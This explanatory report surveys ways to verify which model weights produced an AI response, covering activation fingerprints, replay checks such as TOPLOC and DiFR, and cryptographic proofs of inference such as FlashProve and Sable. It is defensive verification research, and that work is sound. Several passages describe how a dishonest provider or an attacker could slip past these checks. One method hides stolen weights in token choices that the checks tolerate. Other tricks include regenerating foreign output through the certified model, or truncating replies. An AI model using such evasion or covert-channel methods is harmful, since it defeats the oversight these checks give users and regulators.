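The comparison between two models uses Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number of different tokens across the two lists. If two lists of 20 tokens share 18, they contain 22 different tokens in total, so their similarity is 18/22, or about 0.82. The final score is the average similarity over all 250 prompts.

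| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Separate measurements using 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and its 8-bit version | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and its 4-bit version | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its 4-bit version | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its base model | 0.81 |
| Pythia models trained separately on identical data (average) | 0.48 |
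| Three fine-tuned models and their documented bases (average) | 0.39 |
| Models with no documented relationship (average) | 0.22 |

The results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct are a serious problem for any verifier who wants to use a single similarity threshold. Its developers made this assistant by further training a base model. The 4-bit version of the assistant has a similarity of 0.82 to the original, and the base model has a similarity of 0.81, so a threshold of 0.80 would accept both. An auditor might reasonably authorise the 4-bit version, but would not want to apply findings about the assistant to a model without the assistant's training.

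With a separate reference for the 4-bit version, a verifier could require a similarity close to the 0.98 found in repeated measurements, and the base model would easily fail. It is less clear whether a harmful copy made with much lighter fine-tuning would fail, since the study mostly compared models whose training differed substantially.

TokenPrint also shows that models can resemble each other without sharing any weights. The Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same data, resembled each other more, on average, than the three fine-tuned models resembled their bases. This held after Wu and colleagues subtracted the overlap that arises because models favour common tokens, although the gap narrowed to 0.35 versus 0.33. A high score may therefore reflect similar training data rather than the same weights.

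The resemblance also appeared early in training. Two Pythia models had reached a corrected similarity of 0.25 after 0.7% of training, when only 2% of the factual prompts had a correct answer among the 20 tokens. The fingerprint seems to reflect the influence of the training data long before a model becomes useful, so it is much better evidence of a model's history than of its present behaviour.

Even for ancestry, the fingerprint narrows the search but does not always identify the parent. In a test of five models that DeepSeek had built from known bases, with 33 candidates ranked for each, the true base came first only once but was in the top two every time. For two of the models, an instruction-trained version of the base ranked above the base itself.

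Wu and colleagues warn against treating a score as "standalone proof" of a model's training history, and they don't propose a threshold for deciding individual cases. The method could help an investigator choose which models to examine, but its published results don't support using it alone to renew or withdraw a certificate.

The readings also became more informative towards the end of the network. They separated related from unrelated pairs with an AUC of 0.72 a quarter of the way through and 0.90 at the final output (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A verifier would therefore gain little from access to hidden states for this task. Coslett's claim that hidden states best identify a specific model may still be correct, because recognising relatives is a different task from recognising one exact model.

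### Who takes the measurement?

A commercial API normally returns text and sometimes a few token probabilities, not hidden states. Unless the auditor has special access, the provider has to take the measurement and report it. The user then has to trust the provider, as they do today with the names and codes that providers attach to their responses. Better geometric methods can't solve this, because a dishonest provider can measure the certified model and report a perfect match while running a different one.

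An auditor could install measuring software on the provider's servers, but would have to ensure that it reads the model that answers users. The provider controls the operating system, the routing of requests and the memory the software reads. Coslett's wider framework uses protected hardware to tie a measured fingerprint to particular weights, which suggests that the fingerprint is not enough on its own. But if the hardware can reliably report what the server has loaded, it can also report a hash of the weights, which can be compared exactly, without a threshold that could be disputed.

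A verifier who holds the certified weights could make this kind of cheating harder by recomputing the activations for users' own requests.

Activation fingerprints seem most useful when the operator wants to know which model is running. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could enrol the model after an audit and measure it every hour. The check might catch an engineer's mistake, a forgotten adapter or an intruder who had replaced the model but left its credentials intact. Coslett's three substitutions resemble this situation. The hospital should also compare file hashes.

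### Has anyone replicated the work?

No independent replication of Coslett's results appears to have been published. Coslett is the only named author of the series and runs it through a company, Fall Risk AI, which lists four patent applications on the papers. Papers five to thirteen appeared between 8 March and 2 April 2026, which left outsiders little time to test one result before the next paper built on it. None of this shows that the measurements are wrong, but before relying on them, a regulator would need someone without a stake in the method to confirm its error rates.

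Coslett has made some of the checking easier by publishing the proof files, which anyone can run, and machine-readable results of the substitution test. To reproduce the central claims, however, an outside team would also need to fix the inputs and threshold in advance, choose its own models and include fine-tuned copies that Coslett had not seen.

The product Coslett has released works differently from the method in the papers. In a May 2026 Hacker News profile under the name anthonycoslett, Coslett describes Trustfall Lite, a free tool that hashes downloaded model files and checks the hashes against a signed public registry. The profile lists Trustfall Deep, a protocol meant to identify models while they run, as still "in design".

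## Can recomputing a response show which weights produced it?

Recomputing a response can show whether the certified weights would have produced it, sometimes bit for bit. The verifier needs a copy of those weights, the exact prompt and the settings the provider used. This check can use a response that a user received, whereas fingerprints rely on prepared prompts, so a provider can't pass it by recognising test prompts and treating them differently.

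### Replaying a response

When the provider answers a request, it logs the prompt, the output and a compact record of the activations. A verifier later picks some of the logged responses at random, runs the reference model on the same tokens and compares the resulting activations with the record.

Checking a response takes less work than writing it. A model needs a forward pass for each new token, but the verifier already has the full text and can process all the tokens in a single pass, known as prefill. *DiFR* estimates that prefill handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation.

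### Why honest replays differ

Two honest runs of the same model often give slightly different numbers, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. If the next step subtracts 100, one run continues with 0 and the other with 1, although the exact answer is 0.8.

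A graphics chip splits long sums into parts and adds the parts in parallel. The split depends on the chip, the kernel (the small program that carries out the operation) and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). The same question can therefore get a different answer when the server is busy.

Mixture-of-experts models are even noisier because they send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and a tiny rounding difference can change which experts are chosen. In some designs the choice also depends on other users' requests in the same batch. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the highest-scoring token.

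### TOPLOC

An ordinary hash of the activations would be useless here, since one rounding difference would change it completely. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, use a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar results for similar inputs. They found that rounding mostly disturbs small values, like the 0 or 1 left over in the example above, so they record only the largest ones:

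1. After every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the last hidden state and finds its 128 largest values.
2. The provider fits a polynomial through 128 points, each of which pairs a value's position in the hidden state with the value itself. The fitting uses whole-number arithmetic, which adds no rounding errors.
3. The provider stores the polynomial's 128 coefficients and one number needed to decode the positions. This takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 for the full hidden states of 32 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B.
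4. The verifier replays the tokens, finds the 128 largest values in the new hidden state and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. Where the positions agree, the polynomial returns the provider's values. Elsewhere it returns meaningless numbers.
5. The verifier compares the two sets of values. Computers store such numbers in a kind of scientific notation, with an exponent for the scale and a mantissa for the digits. For 16-bit models, the check fails if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas of the others differ by more than 10 units on average or have a median difference above 8.

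In the tests, every honest response passed, even when the provider and the verifier used different chips or kernels. The check detected every substitution among four models, and every case where the provider had secretly added one of three system prompts, such as an instruction to praise tacos. Detecting hidden system prompts is useful for certification because a hash of the weights would not reveal them.

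The perfect score is weaker evidence that TOPLOC can detect the substitutions that matter most for safety. None of the four models was a fine-tuned copy of another, so the tests don't show whether TOPLOC would detect a copy fine-tuned to remove its refusals. Ong and colleagues also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit runs, and *DiFR* reports that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect quantisation.

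### Activation-DiFR and Token-DiFR

Activation-DiFR replaces the polynomial with a random projection. The provider and the verifier use a shared random seed to create the same table P, which has only a few rows. Each multiplies its own hidden state by P, which reduces thousands of numbers to perhaps eight. The verifier then measures the distance between the two short lists:

d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖,

where a is the provider's hidden state and â is the verifier's. A theorem called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections roughly preserve distances, so two hidden states that are far apart will usually have projections that are far apart too.

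The researchers compared how much storage the two methods needed to detect a subtle change, in which the server kept the correct weights but used 8 bits to store its KV cache, the intermediate results for earlier tokens. The table gives the bytes per token needed for an AUC of at least 0.999, counting only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches.

| Model and chips | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
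|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, provider and verifier on the same type of chip | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same type of chip | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different types of chip | 7.25 | 32 |

Activation-DiFR had lower overhead in every case, but the choice of chips made a bigger difference than the choice of method. For the Qwen model, which is a mixture of experts, using different chips raised Activation-DiFR's overhead about 26-fold.

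Token-DiFR needs no record of activations, because it takes its evidence from the choice of tokens. In a common sampling method, the software adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the token's logit, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise. The noise comes from a random seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can regenerate it exactly. The verifier works out which token should have won and measures how far the provider's token fell short.

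Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of 0.2 and 1.1. The totals are 2.2 and 2.1, so the first token should be chosen. If the provider returned the second token, rounding might explain the difference, because the totals are only 0.1 apart. If the second token's noise had been −1, its total would have been 0, and rounding could hardly explain a gap of 2.2.

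In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. The next table shows the smallest tested token sample that reached an AUC of 0.99 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, again counting only thresholds with a false positive rate below 1%.

| Change by the provider | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 1,000 | 4 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 10,000 | 16 |
| Wrong random seed | 100 | Not reached with 16 |
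| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Not reached with 10,000 | Not reached with 16 |

When the provider and the verifier had identical hardware and software, Token-DiFR could detect even the temperature change within a few thousand tokens. Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens to detect altered weights because it gets evidence from every token, including those that match. Token-DiFR can catch faults in how the software chooses tokens, which a check on the weights would miss. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a serving bug that had stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen, and the company had not noticed it for weeks.

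The experiments covered changes in precision and sampling, but not fine-tuned copies. A copy fine-tuned to remove refusals may answer a harmless question in the same words as the original, in which case Token-DiFR would provide almost no evidence of the change. But if a user asks for help with a weapon, the copy would comply and the certified model would refuse, so the mismatch should be obvious within a few tokens. If the verifier samples real traffic, the evidence should therefore be strongest on the responses the certificate was meant to prevent. Nobody seems to have tested this, though the experiment would be simple.

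*DiFR* also reports a trial on five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers sent each company 2,000 prompts at a temperature of zero, which removes the need for a seed, and replayed about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results fitted the nearly 16-bit service it advertises, and Silicon Flow's fitted its advertised 8-bit service. Results from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A replay can therefore show that something has changed, but not whether it was the weights. A dishonest host could also serve the right model only at a temperature of zero, so checking ordinary traffic requires hosts to let users set the seed and to disclose how they sample.

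### What the tolerance lets through

A verifier that tolerates numerical noise also gives a dishonest provider some freedom to alter outputs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much this helps an attacker who controls a company's server and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. The attacker encodes data by choosing some tokens over others, and the verifier uses Token-DiFR to flag choices that rounding can't explain.

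In the paper's experiments, rounding left the next token undetermined at about 2% of positions. If the attacker can choose between two tokens at each of these positions, each choice carries one bit, so a 500-token answer can hide about 10 bits. A more cautious bound for Qwen3-30B-A3B limits the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. A server that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day could then leak less than 5 gigabytes a day, and stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The false-positive rate behind this result is unclear, because the paper gives it as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

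A provider who wants to serve a different model would gain little from this freedom, since the certified weights still determine about 98% of the tokens. But the provider could hide messages, and perhaps influence an answer where two words were almost equally likely.

This freedom grows as the verifier accepts more set-ups. With the Qwen model, *DiFR* found that one legitimate software package differed from the reference about as much as an 8-bit KV cache did. A verifier who tolerated that package would struggle to detect the 8-bit cache, so the researchers left the package out of their main baseline. In certification, the sameness rule would have to specify in advance which set-ups are acceptable.

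A strict tolerance can also cause a verifier to reject honest answers. Rinberg and colleagues report that their scoring method gave about 0.1% of correctly chosen Qwen tokens the worst possible score. If such tokens occur at random, about 39% of honest 500-token answers contain at least one. A verifier therefore has to combine evidence from many tokens before accusing anyone.

Rinberg and colleagues point out that even a perfect match of activations shows only that a response can be reconstructed from the certified weights, not that the provider generated it that way. A provider could write the answer with another model and then run the text through the certified one to get a flawless record. That would cancel much of the saving from using a cheaper model, though not all of it, because prefill costs less than generation. The added cost would hardly deter a provider with a motive other than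 money. This kind of substitution is harder under Token-DiFR because the seed fixes nearly every token, as long as the provider can't choose the seed to suit the answer.

### Exact replay

If the verifier could repeat every rounding step, there would be no need for a tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that this is often possible with ordinary serving software. Repeated runs gave identical results to the last bit when Cankaya held five things constant:

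- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format the server uses
- the way the server divides the model among chips
- the versions of the software and kernels
- the batch size at each forward pass

The other requests in a batch affected the result only through their number and length, not their content. Cankaya found true randomness only in some kernels for weights stored as integers, where different parts of the chip add to a running total in whatever order they finish. Qwen3 8B gave varying results with one integer-weight kernel and constant results with another.

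The batch size is the only item on the list that changes constantly, and recording it takes one whole number per forward pass. A provider doesn't need to record it if it uses kernels whose results don't depend on batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for an earlier version of these kernels, from Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and DeepSeek's report that its V4 kernels have minimal overhead.

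The verifier doesn't need the provider's type of chip either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. In a test on the attention layers of Qwen3-4B with 4,000 tokens, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly.

This kind of emulation is slow, but the verifier needs to recompute only a sample of responses. If a provider misreports one response in 1,000, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that three server processors could do the raw arithmetic for such a sample in a day. Emulating the rounding would take at least ten times as much computation, so the verifier might need 30 or more processors.

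With exact replay, the provider can store an ordinary hash of one late hidden state. Even a lightly fine-tuned copy would almost certainly change at least one bit of that state, so its hash wouldn't match. But an honest provider who forgot to report a software update would almost certainly fail the check too. In one of Cankaya's comparisons, moving between two versions of Nvidia's software changed the hidden states by 1% to 5%. Providers would also have to disclose any custom kernels, which some treat as trade secrets. The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or chips from makers other than Nvidia, although several mixture-of-experts models gave identical results when Cankaya reran them on the same hardware.

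### Who has to hold the weights?

Every replay method described so far requires running the reference model. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this for an open-weight model, as the trial on five hosts shows. For closed models, *DiFR* states that its methods let the developer check its own servers but do not let outside users do so. By the same reasoning, a developer could check the cloud companies that serve its model under licence. A hospital that buys access to a closed model would have to rely on an auditor who has a copy of the weights or access to a machine that holds one. The auditor would also have to check that the copy's hash matches the one from enrolment.

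*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol for verifiers who hold only a commitment to the weights. The provider builds a Merkle tree by hashing each value in a long list, then repeatedly combining the hashes until one remains. The provider can later reveal any value, along with a few hashes that prove it was on the original list.

The developer publishes such a commitment to the certified weights. For each response, the provider also commits to all the activations before the verifier chooses a random path through the network, from an output neuron back to the input. At each layer, the provider reveals the chosen neuron's activation and all the weights and activations that feed into it. The verifier then recomputes the neuron's activation from those inputs. If neurons with activations of 2 and 1 feed into a ReLU neuron through weights of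 3 and 4, its activation must be 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so a provider who committed to 12 fails the check.

The protocol is fast because it checks only a tiny part of the computation. For Llama-2-7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a full cryptographic proof. The record for one path is about 3.4 megabytes.

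The researchers compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base model, which is close to the case that matters for a certificate. The activations differed on every path they tested. However, they measured the distance from the genuine model's activations, which a verifier without the weights never sees. The actual check tests whether the provider's own numbers are consistent with the committed weights. The two are related, but the actual check's error rates still need to be measured, including on honest runs that use different chips.

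A provider who tampers with a single neuron is much harder to catch. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of visiting the altered one, so a 95% chance of detection takes about 12,300 paths. Each path also reveals all the weights leading into the neurons it visits, so 12,300 paths would reveal about 95% of that layer's weights. The protocol is therefore suited to catching routine use of a different model, but it can't offer strong protection against careful tampering while keeping a closed model secret. The paper leaves full security for language models as an open problem and discusses ways to hide the revealed values.

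### Evidence from outside the provider's logs

Most of these methods also rely on the provider's records. A provider could log one response and send the user another, or leave some requests out of the log. Rinberg and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming a secure log that nobody can alter.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a way to collect the evidence independently. The working paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic risks from AI, is about a possible treaty between rival countries. The proposal separates capturing the evidence from evaluating it.

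Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, sit on the links between a group of AI servers and the outside. Each tap hashes all the traffic without interpreting it and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The provider receives the same hashes and can confirm that the tap sends nothing else. The provider has to keep the original data or be able to reproduce it exactly.

Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The provider must feed the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own facility, so the weights and the users' data never leave it. At least three systems work there in parallel. The provider trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the third. Each system confirms that the data match the hashes and replays the computation. The hardware that does the replaying never receives the output the provider claimed, so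 it can't copy it. If the systems agree, they release a minimal verdict.

For a closed model, this would let the verifier test the certified weights without taking a copy away, and it would prevent the provider from showing the verifier a different response from the one it sent out. It would also require a great deal of physical security. Guards and sensors would have to ensure that no cable bypasses the taps, and inspectors would have to examine the equipment. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

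Nobody has built the complete system. It is unclear how much of the traffic leaving an AI server a replay can account for, because the same cables also carry file transfers, maintenance sessions and other data that no model produced. It is also unclear what should happen when a replay fails. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray, and Cankaya argues that both sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate it.

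## Can cryptographic proofs or trusted hardware tie a response to certified weights?

Both can, at least in prototypes. A cryptographic proof lets a user check that a response came from committed weights without seeing the weights, but producing the proof takes tens of times as much computing as producing the response. Trusted hardware adds much less computing, but the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever approved the software running on it. Both could help with closed models, where most users can't recompute a response because they don't have the weights.

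### How a proof of inference works

A proof of inference involves four steps:

1. The provider publishes a weight commitment.
2. The provider runs the model on a user's prompt and returns the response.
3. The provider computes a proof that the committed weights turn this prompt into this response. It can do this later, in batches, when its computers are less busy.
4. The user runs a verification program on the commitment, the prompt, the response and the proof. The program accepts or rejects the proof without needing the weights.

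Cryptographers ask for three properties of a proof system. Completeness means that an honest provider can produce a proof that the verifier accepts; without it, there would be false rejections. Soundness means that a dishonest provider has only a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept a false statement, so a failure here would cause false acceptances. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true. If this property failed, the proof would harm the provider by leaking the weights.

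Many of these systems produce a zkSNARK, a zero-knowledge proof that is short compared with the computation and requires no exchange of messages between the provider and the verifier. In an interactive proof, the verifier repeatedly challenges the provider with random numbers. To remove this exchange, the provider calculates each challenge by hashing its own earlier messages, which makes the challenges hard for it to control. The result is a file that anyone can check later.

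### Checking a matrix product cheaply

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, and a verifier who repeated them all would gain little from having a proof. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) and *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoid this repetition with sumcheck, a protocol from 1992.

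Suppose that a layer multiplies activations H by weights W, and the provider claims that the result is C:

| Table | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| H | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| W | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

The verifier first reduces the claim about the whole table to a claim about one number. It picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and uses the first to mix rows and the second to mix columns. With 2, it takes −1 times the first row plus 2 times the second, which turns H into (5, 6). With 3, it takes −2 times the first column plus 3 times the second, which turns W into (8, 10). Mixing the rows of C with 2 and its columns with 3 gives 100. If C is correct, 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 must also equal 100, and it does. If any entry of C were wrong, the two results would differ for almost every random choice.

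This example leaves a sum of only two products, but a real layer leaves thousands. Sumcheck lets the verifier confirm the total without adding them up:

1. The provider draws a line through each pair of numbers. The line f(x) = 5 + x equals 5 at x = 0 and 6 at x = 1, and g(x) = 8 + 2x equals 8 and 10.
2. The provider multiplies the lines and sends the result, p(x) = 2x² + 18x + 40.
3. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
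4. The verifier picks another random number, say 4, and calculates p(4) = 144. The provider must now show that f(4) × g(4) has the same value, and 9 × 16 = 144.

A provider who falsely claimed a total of 101 would have to send a different quadratic in the second step. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the false claim would almost certainly fail the check at the random point. Sable draws these random numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possible values, which makes a lucky guess practically impossible.

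For a sum of 4,096 products, the provider and the verifier repeat the procedure 12 times, halving the number of terms each time. The provider sends three numbers per round, for a total of 36. At the end, the verifier needs the values of one random mixture of the activations and one of the weights, like the 9 and 16 above. The provider and the verifier reduce the claim about the activations to a claim about the previous layer, and continue layer by layer back to the prompt. For the weights, the provider uses a kind of commitment that lets it prove the value of a mixture without sending the whole table.

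Sumcheck catches small changes as well as large ones, because one wrong entry changes the result at almost every random point. The protocol that checks random paths through a network needs less computation, but it usually misses a single altered neuron in a layer of 4,096.

Two complications make real systems harder to build. Some steps in a language model, such as the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities, are not simple multiplications. Sable replaces them with tables of allowed inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that each pair it used appears in the table. Proof systems also calculate with remainders after division by a large prime, which can hide an error. If the prime were 7, for example, 9 would wrap around to 2, and the two would look the same. Sable's prime is about 2³¹, and its design includes limits that prevent any calculation from wrapping around.

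### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype for proofs of inference. The company's Frontier Red Team built the system with researchers from EPFL, MIT, StarkWare and elsewhere. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from Meta with about 400 billion weights.

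Only about 17 billion of those weights are active for each token, and the computation needed for a proof depends on the active ones. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, describes a system in which the provider spends about 39 minutes offline committing to the weights, then produces a proof for each request. One Nvidia H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens per second when it handles 24 requests together. A request proved alone runs at about 17 tokens per second, so 1,024 tokens take about a minute.

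Each 1,024-token request has an 18.78-megabyte proof, which an ordinary processor can check in about 17 seconds using 24 threads, or 21 seconds using one. The user also downloads about 6.5 megabytes once for the commitment. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only proof of this model before FlashProve took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number at its batch rate.

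Proving a response still takes much more chip time than generating it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that a proof took about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary serving, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. A provider who proved every response would therefore need roughly 70 to 95 times as many chips for the proofs as for the responses.

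Sampling would make this practical. Suppose an auditor randomly picks 300 of a day's responses after the provider has sent them, and demands a proof of each. If each request has 1,024 tokens, one H100 could produce all the proofs in about 46 minutes, and the auditor could check them in about 85 minutes. If all 300 passed, the auditor could use the rule of three to conclude, with 95% confidence, that substitution affected at most about 1% of the day's responses. An auditor who holds the weights could get similar evidence with less work by recomputing the responses.

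This calculation assumes that each proof covers a complete response, but FlashProve's proofs don't by default. Solberg, who built the competing Sable system, explains that a default proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser criterion. FlashProve also doesn't check the random sampling that services commonly use to pick tokens, and it accepts a truncated reply as valid. A provider could therefore remove a warning from the end of an answer and still have a valid proof of the rest.

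FlashProve limits each request to 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, which is too short for many documents and long conversations. The random masking that hides the weights in its commitment also lasts for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests. A busy service that proved every response could reach that limit quickly and would then need to make a new commitment. A certificate would need a procedure for adding the new commitment without repeating the safety tests.

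Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress". It suggests that independent evaluators could use such proofs to confirm that a provider is serving the model they tested, and that regulators could use them to check that a provider serves only approved models. For now, FlashProve is better evidence that these uses are technically possible than that providers could adopt them soon.

### What the formal verification covers

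The FlashProve team proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge for the protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. These checks are especially useful because Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system, and people can find Claude's design choices hard to audit. The team also wrote two verification programs. The Lean program is slow but provably accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The C++ program is faster and intended for everyday use, and it agreed with the Lean program on every test proof.

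The remaining risk is a mismatch between the theorem and the software. According to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they express the intended guarantees. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* estimates that this can mean auditing a thousand lines of Lean for a full cryptographic protocol. The company still found this significantly easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about using Lean in mathematics, also considers Lean code an important signal but recommends specific tests if an AI wrote it.

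The team did not formally verify the program that produces the proofs. This matters more to the provider than to users. A faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it may fail to produce valid proofs for honest responses. The prover also adds the random masking, so a mistake there could leak information about the weights. A developer with valuable weights would have good reason to examine the program closely before using it.

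### Sable and DeepProve

Sable, also from November 2026, proves more about each response but does not hide the weights. DeepProve is a zero-knowledge system whose published tests used much smaller models.

| | FlashProve | Sable | DeepProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B and two Qwen3 models | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 |
| Tokens proved per second | About 110 | About 44 (Qwen2.5-32B) | About 2.9 (GPT-2) and 1.4 (Gemma 3) |
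| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply, including sampling | All generated tokens |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| Zero knowledge | Yes | No | Yes |

The speeds come from different hardware and models, so they don't show which method is best. Solberg compares time per active weight and finds FlashProve about as fast as Sable on ordinary models and 6 to 11 times faster on a mixture-of-experts model. Gailly and colleagues raised DeepProve's speed to 1,855 tokens per minute by dividing the work among several machines.

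Sable handles contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, and its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the same tokens in Solberg's own serving software. A proof for a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B costs about 6.4 cents at public chip prices. The proof covers the choice of each token and the rule for stopping, so a provider can't secretly shorten the reply. The random seed depends on a number the user supplies, which prevents the provider from trying many seeds until it gets an answer it likes.

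Sable's proofs are large, at about 111 to 500 megabytes, and each reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. In its current form, Sable is therefore meant for open-weight models and for verifiers, such as auditors, who can handle large files. Anyone who can run an open-weight model can already check a response by recomputing it, so Sable would be more useful to a hospital that lacks the hardware to run a 32-billion-weight model but can spare a processor for a minute to check a proof.

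The computation needed for proofs is falling quickly. In a talk described in *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois argued that recent progress makes real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

### The proved model may differ from the served model

FlashProve and Sable convert the model into a version that uses only whole numbers and prove that version's calculation, not the usual floating-point one, in which rounding varies with the hardware and the number of requests in a batch. The conversion changes some of the model's answers.

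In FlashProve's tests on two sets of text, the whole-number model's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7%. But on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, Sable's versions of the two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. The conversion seems to preserve most of a model's ability while changing many of its exact words.

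If 6.8% of tokens differed independently, the two versions would agree on an entire 100-token reply less than 0.1% of the time. The real agreement rate may be higher, since a model's own text is probably more predictable than the test text. But a provider that serves the 16-bit model would still often have no exact proof for an honest answer.

The provider could solve this by serving the whole-number version to everyone, as Solberg intends. The auditor should then test that version and list it as an authorised deployment, because safety results for the 16-bit model may not carry over exactly. Sable's conversion program is deterministic, so an auditor with the original weights can repeat the conversion and confirm the result. But the provider would have to give up its existing serving software and accept some loss of accuracy.

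In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, tries to prove the ordinary floating-point calculation instead. In this design, the provider records intermediate results while the model runs normally and later proves that a random sample of the calculations falls within known limits for rounding error. The commitment also covers the hidden system prompt and the sampling rule. Most proofs of inference leave out both, along with filters, tools and routing.

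In Song's tests on five models, none of 1.85 million blocks of honest matrix calculations exceeded the limits. Proving a response from Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion weights, took about 450 seconds. Song has not yet completed the argument that the faster version of the software is zero-knowledge.

The sampling greatly reduces the computation the proof requires, but it also weakens the guarantee. At the default setting, a provider could skip or alter almost half of the calculation and still have its proof accepted. If half of the calculation is wrong, 105 random samples all miss the errors with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁵, so even a provider that retried 2⁶⁴ times would almost certainly fail. If only 1% is wrong, the samples miss the errors with probability 0.99¹⁰⁵, or about 35%, and a provider that can retry in private would need only about three attempts.

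Song chose the default to catch providers who save money by serving a smaller or more heavily quantised model, since these changes affect most of the calculation. A safety certificate also has to exclude small, targeted changes. Fine-tuning a few layers might remove some refusals while altering only a small part of the calculation. Song allows stricter settings, but lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 across the three groups of checks, and the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work. Even at 10%, the guarantee wouldn't cover a change affecting 1% of the calculation.

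### Can a provider commit to the wrong weights?

Coslett objects that a proof of inference only connects a response to a commitment, and a provider can commit to any weights. It could fine-tune away a model's refusals, commit to the resulting weights and produce a valid proof for every dangerous answer. Coslett therefore argues that a verifier needs a separate way to establish which model the provider committed to. The proposed framework uses an activation fingerprint for this, with trusted hardware linking the fingerprint to the weights.

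The objection is right if nobody has examined the committed weights. An auditor can solve this at enrolment by evaluating those weights and naming the commitment in the certificate. The auditor's findings are then about those exact weights, so the proof doesn't need to establish which model they are. If the provider later commits to a different model, its proofs will refer to a different commitment, and the verifier will reject them.

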